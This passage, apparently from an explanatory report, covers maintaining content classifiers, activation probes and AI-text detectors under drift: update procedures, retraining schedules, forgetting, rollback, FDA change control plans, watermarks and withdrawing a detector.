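1. Label 300 items from the new mix of traffic and use them to update the probes.
2. Test the updated probes on a separate block of 300 labelled items.
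3. Accept the update if sensitivity is no more than 5 points below its level before the drift, and the share of safe items blocked is no more than 5 points above.
4. Otherwise label another 300 items and try again, up to four attempts.

The procedure accepted an update in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels, including the test block.

But sensitivity on the test block rose in only 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points. If about a fifth of the items in a test block were unsafe, as in a larger pool from the same study, that gain means catching roughly one more unsafe item.

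So in 35 of the 79 successes, the old probes caught at least as many unsafe items in the same test block as the new ones, and would have met the sensitivity standard without any update. The 79 successes are the episodes in which the system was acceptable after the procedure, often because it had not lost much sensitivity in the first place. The labels restored sensitivity in at most 44 episodes, and probably fewer, because some gains of one or two items will be due to chance.

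The acceptance rule could also let sensitivity decline over time. After each accepted update, Sandoval and Topcu used the new test result as the standard for the next update. With a tolerance of 5 points, four updates could lower the standard by 20 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original standard would prevent that.

If no update passes, the last resort is to fine-tune the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu did this for one episode, using 480 labelled items:

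| System | Sensitivity | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier with updated probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier with updated probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning alone raised sensitivity the most but also blocked more safe items. With updated probes added, the fine-tuned classifier was barely better than the original. The original classifier with updated probes also met the standard in a larger test, so the episode doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

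A few hundred labels were enough partly because unsafe items were common. On the messaging service, a random sample of 300 messages would usually contain no harmful ones, so the operator would first have to find some by sampling where misses are likely. The method also requires access to the classifier's activations, which companies that rent a classifier through an API don't have. The labels came from a language model, and the drift came from a dataset's own categories rather than real traffic.

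### When to retrain

Retraining is the most general repair, and it often works well. In the PNAS experiment, detectors trained on GPT-5's rewrites caught all of them, while those trained on older models caught about a quarter. The main difficulties are retraining soon enough and keeping the old detector's abilities.

Ren and colleagues observed the delay in a commercial product. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, they had it rewrite 100 scientific abstracts, and Pangram labelled only 34% of the results as AI or AI-assisted. Pangram version 3.3.2, released in May, did much better on text from the same model. For about two months, customers may therefore have been using a detector that missed much of this text. In Pangram's own test at the time, however, the detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4 text. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest text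 length or their choice of prompt and data as possible reasons.

A fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it isn't timed to when changes happen. If the messaging service retrains every 13 weeks and the new type appears at a random time, the wait until the next retraining averages six and a half weeks. At 351 extra misses a week, the service would miss about 2,300 more harmful messages in that time. If it instead retrained when an audit raised an alarm, and the audit took three weeks to detect a fall of this size, it would miss about 1,050 more before starting. In both cases, collecting examples and training the detector takes further time.

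Retraining that depends on a trigger won't happen if the trigger misses a change. In two of Sandoval and Topcu's consecutive tests, a new category of harm arrived after the system had adapted to several others, and the drift check never raised an alarm. Nobody labelled those items, so it's unknown whether the classifier was missing them. It is sensible to retrain after alarms and known events, such as a new generator or a change in the rules, and to set a maximum interval between retrainings for the cases that no trigger catches. Neither triggered nor scheduled retraining helps much if the new training examples come only from the detector's own flags.

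### Keeping what the old detector could do

Neural networks trained on new examples can get worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A rise in overall sensitivity can hide this loss. Suppose the messaging service's retrained detector catches 95% of the new type but only 80% of the known types, down from 95%. If the new type makes up 54% of harmful messages, overall sensitivity rises from 60% to 88%. If the new type later shrinks to 10%, the retrained detector catches 81.5% of harmful messages, while the old one would have caught 88.5%.

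Old types can become common again, as several Android malware families did in 2019 after almost disappearing by 2018. An operator should therefore keep old true cases in the training data and test every new version separately on old and new ones. The operator can use the original test set to detect forgetting, though not drift. If the true sensitivity is 95%, an estimate from 400 old cases will typically be within about one percentage point of it.

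Sandoval and Topcu tested their fine-tuned classifier, together with its probes, on 1,290 items from outside the drift episode. In each training run, four to eight verdicts changed from right to wrong and three to eight from wrong to right. The net change was at most 0.4% of the items, so this small update caused almost no forgetting. Longer retraining on many more examples could cause more.

### Trial runs and rollback

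The new detector needs its own threshold. Once that is set, the operator can run the new detector alongside the old one on live traffic, without acting on the new detector's flags, before making the replacement.

A trial run avoids the problem that reviewers of a single detector face. They can't tell low sensitivity from low prevalence, but two detectors that judge the same messages face the same number of harmful ones. If reviewers check all the flags from both, and C is the number they confirm for each detector, then

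S_new / S_old = C_new / C_old.

If reviewers confirm 599 of the old detector's flags and 850 of the new one's, the new detector's sensitivity is 42% higher in relative terms, regardless of how many harmful messages there were. The operator still doesn't know how many harmful messages both detectors missed, so a random audit remains necessary. The operator also shouldn't keep both detectors and flag whatever either one flags, because the false flags add up, as they did when Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together.

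Some faults appear only after launch, so the operator should keep the old model, its threshold and its settings ready. Deciding in advance what would justify a rollback also helps, such as a sharp drop in the share of seeded positives caught. Rolling back a probe can be harder because the old probe was trained on the activations of a particular version of the monitored model. If the company has since updated that model, it may have to restore the earlier version along with the probe.

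### How the FDA handles updates to medical devices

Medical regulators have turned these precautions into a formal procedure. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device may need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the time this takes discourages frequent updates to software that learns from data. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

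In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

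*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve that its manufacturer made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The plan covered data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The new version had to meet the original's preset targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that, in subgroups of patients, the new version was non-inferior to the previous one, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin.

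Fibresolve's targets stayed at the levels used for its first authorization, so a series of slightly worse versions could not gradually lower them. The acceptance rule that Sandoval and Topcu used lacks this safeguard. The subgroup comparison serves the same purpose as testing old and new types of harmful message separately.

The messaging service could write a similar plan. It might allow retraining on new types of scam if the new version catches at least 95% of old cases and 90% of new ones at a false positive rate of no more than 1%. Extending the detector to a new category of harm would need a fresh decision. Setting these thresholds before anyone has seen the results matters more than their exact values, because at that point there is no finished model that people are eager to release.

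Such plans were still uncommon when the FDA published its first final guidance in December 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 (16.7%) of the 168 such devices the agency cleared or approved that year had one, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. It controls how an update happens, but the manufacturer still has to notice that the device needs one.

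### Watermarks that are already in circulation

A company can change its watermark detector, the detection threshold and the way it marks future text, but not text that people have already published.

Lowering the threshold improves detection in both old and new text. In the green-list illustration, the detector catches 69% of 400-token passages in which people have replaced 10% of the tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 5%, it catches 88%. Strengthening the watermark so that 65% of tokens are green instead of 62% would raise detection to 89% without any extra false positives. But the stronger watermark alters the model's word choices more and is present only in text generated after the change. If 70% of the edited passages a publisher checks predate the change, the detector will catch only about 75% of all the edited passages.

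A better detector can sometimes find more of the watermark signal in old text, as Mistral's did with another company's watermark. It can't help with text that never had a watermark or lost it in editing. Detecting a watermark in old text also requires the key used to make it, so a company has to keep retired keys in the detector for as long as the text matters, even though this produces more false matches.

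### Withdrawing a detector

Sometimes no repair is good enough, and developers withdraw the detector. The best-known example is OpenAI's AI text classifier, released in January 2023. In OpenAI's own tests on English text, it caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy.

If a university had run that classifier on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, it would have caught 52 of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 72 of the 800 written by people. Most accusations based on those flags would have been false. The classifier's sensitivity was this low at launch, so drift did not cause its withdrawal. But a detector that drifts to the same error rates is just as unsuitable for accusing people.

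There is also a limit that no detector can overcome. The total variation distance TV between two kinds of text is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A result that Ren and colleagues prove about accuracy implies that

S − f ≤ TV

for any classifier. A sensitivity of 95% at a false positive rate of 1% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.94. If human and AI writing became so similar that TV fell to 0.3, the best possible detector with a false positive rate of 1% would catch 31% of AI text. Nobody can measure TV directly for real writing, but if several retrained detectors all fail on labelled examples of new text, the two kinds of text may have become too similar to separate.

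Low sensitivity alone isn't a reason to withdraw a detector. If the messaging service switched off its detector at 60% sensitivity, weekly misses would rise from 401 to 1,000. The detector remains useful as long as people check its flags and nobody treats an unflagged message as safe. A university that punishes students based on a flag has much less room for error, and it may do better to stop using a detector whose flags it can't check.

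An operator can also stop using a detector on the inputs where it fails. For example, a company whose probe fails on very long prompts could keep using it on shorter ones and send the long ones to a slower, more expensive classifier until it has trained a replacement.
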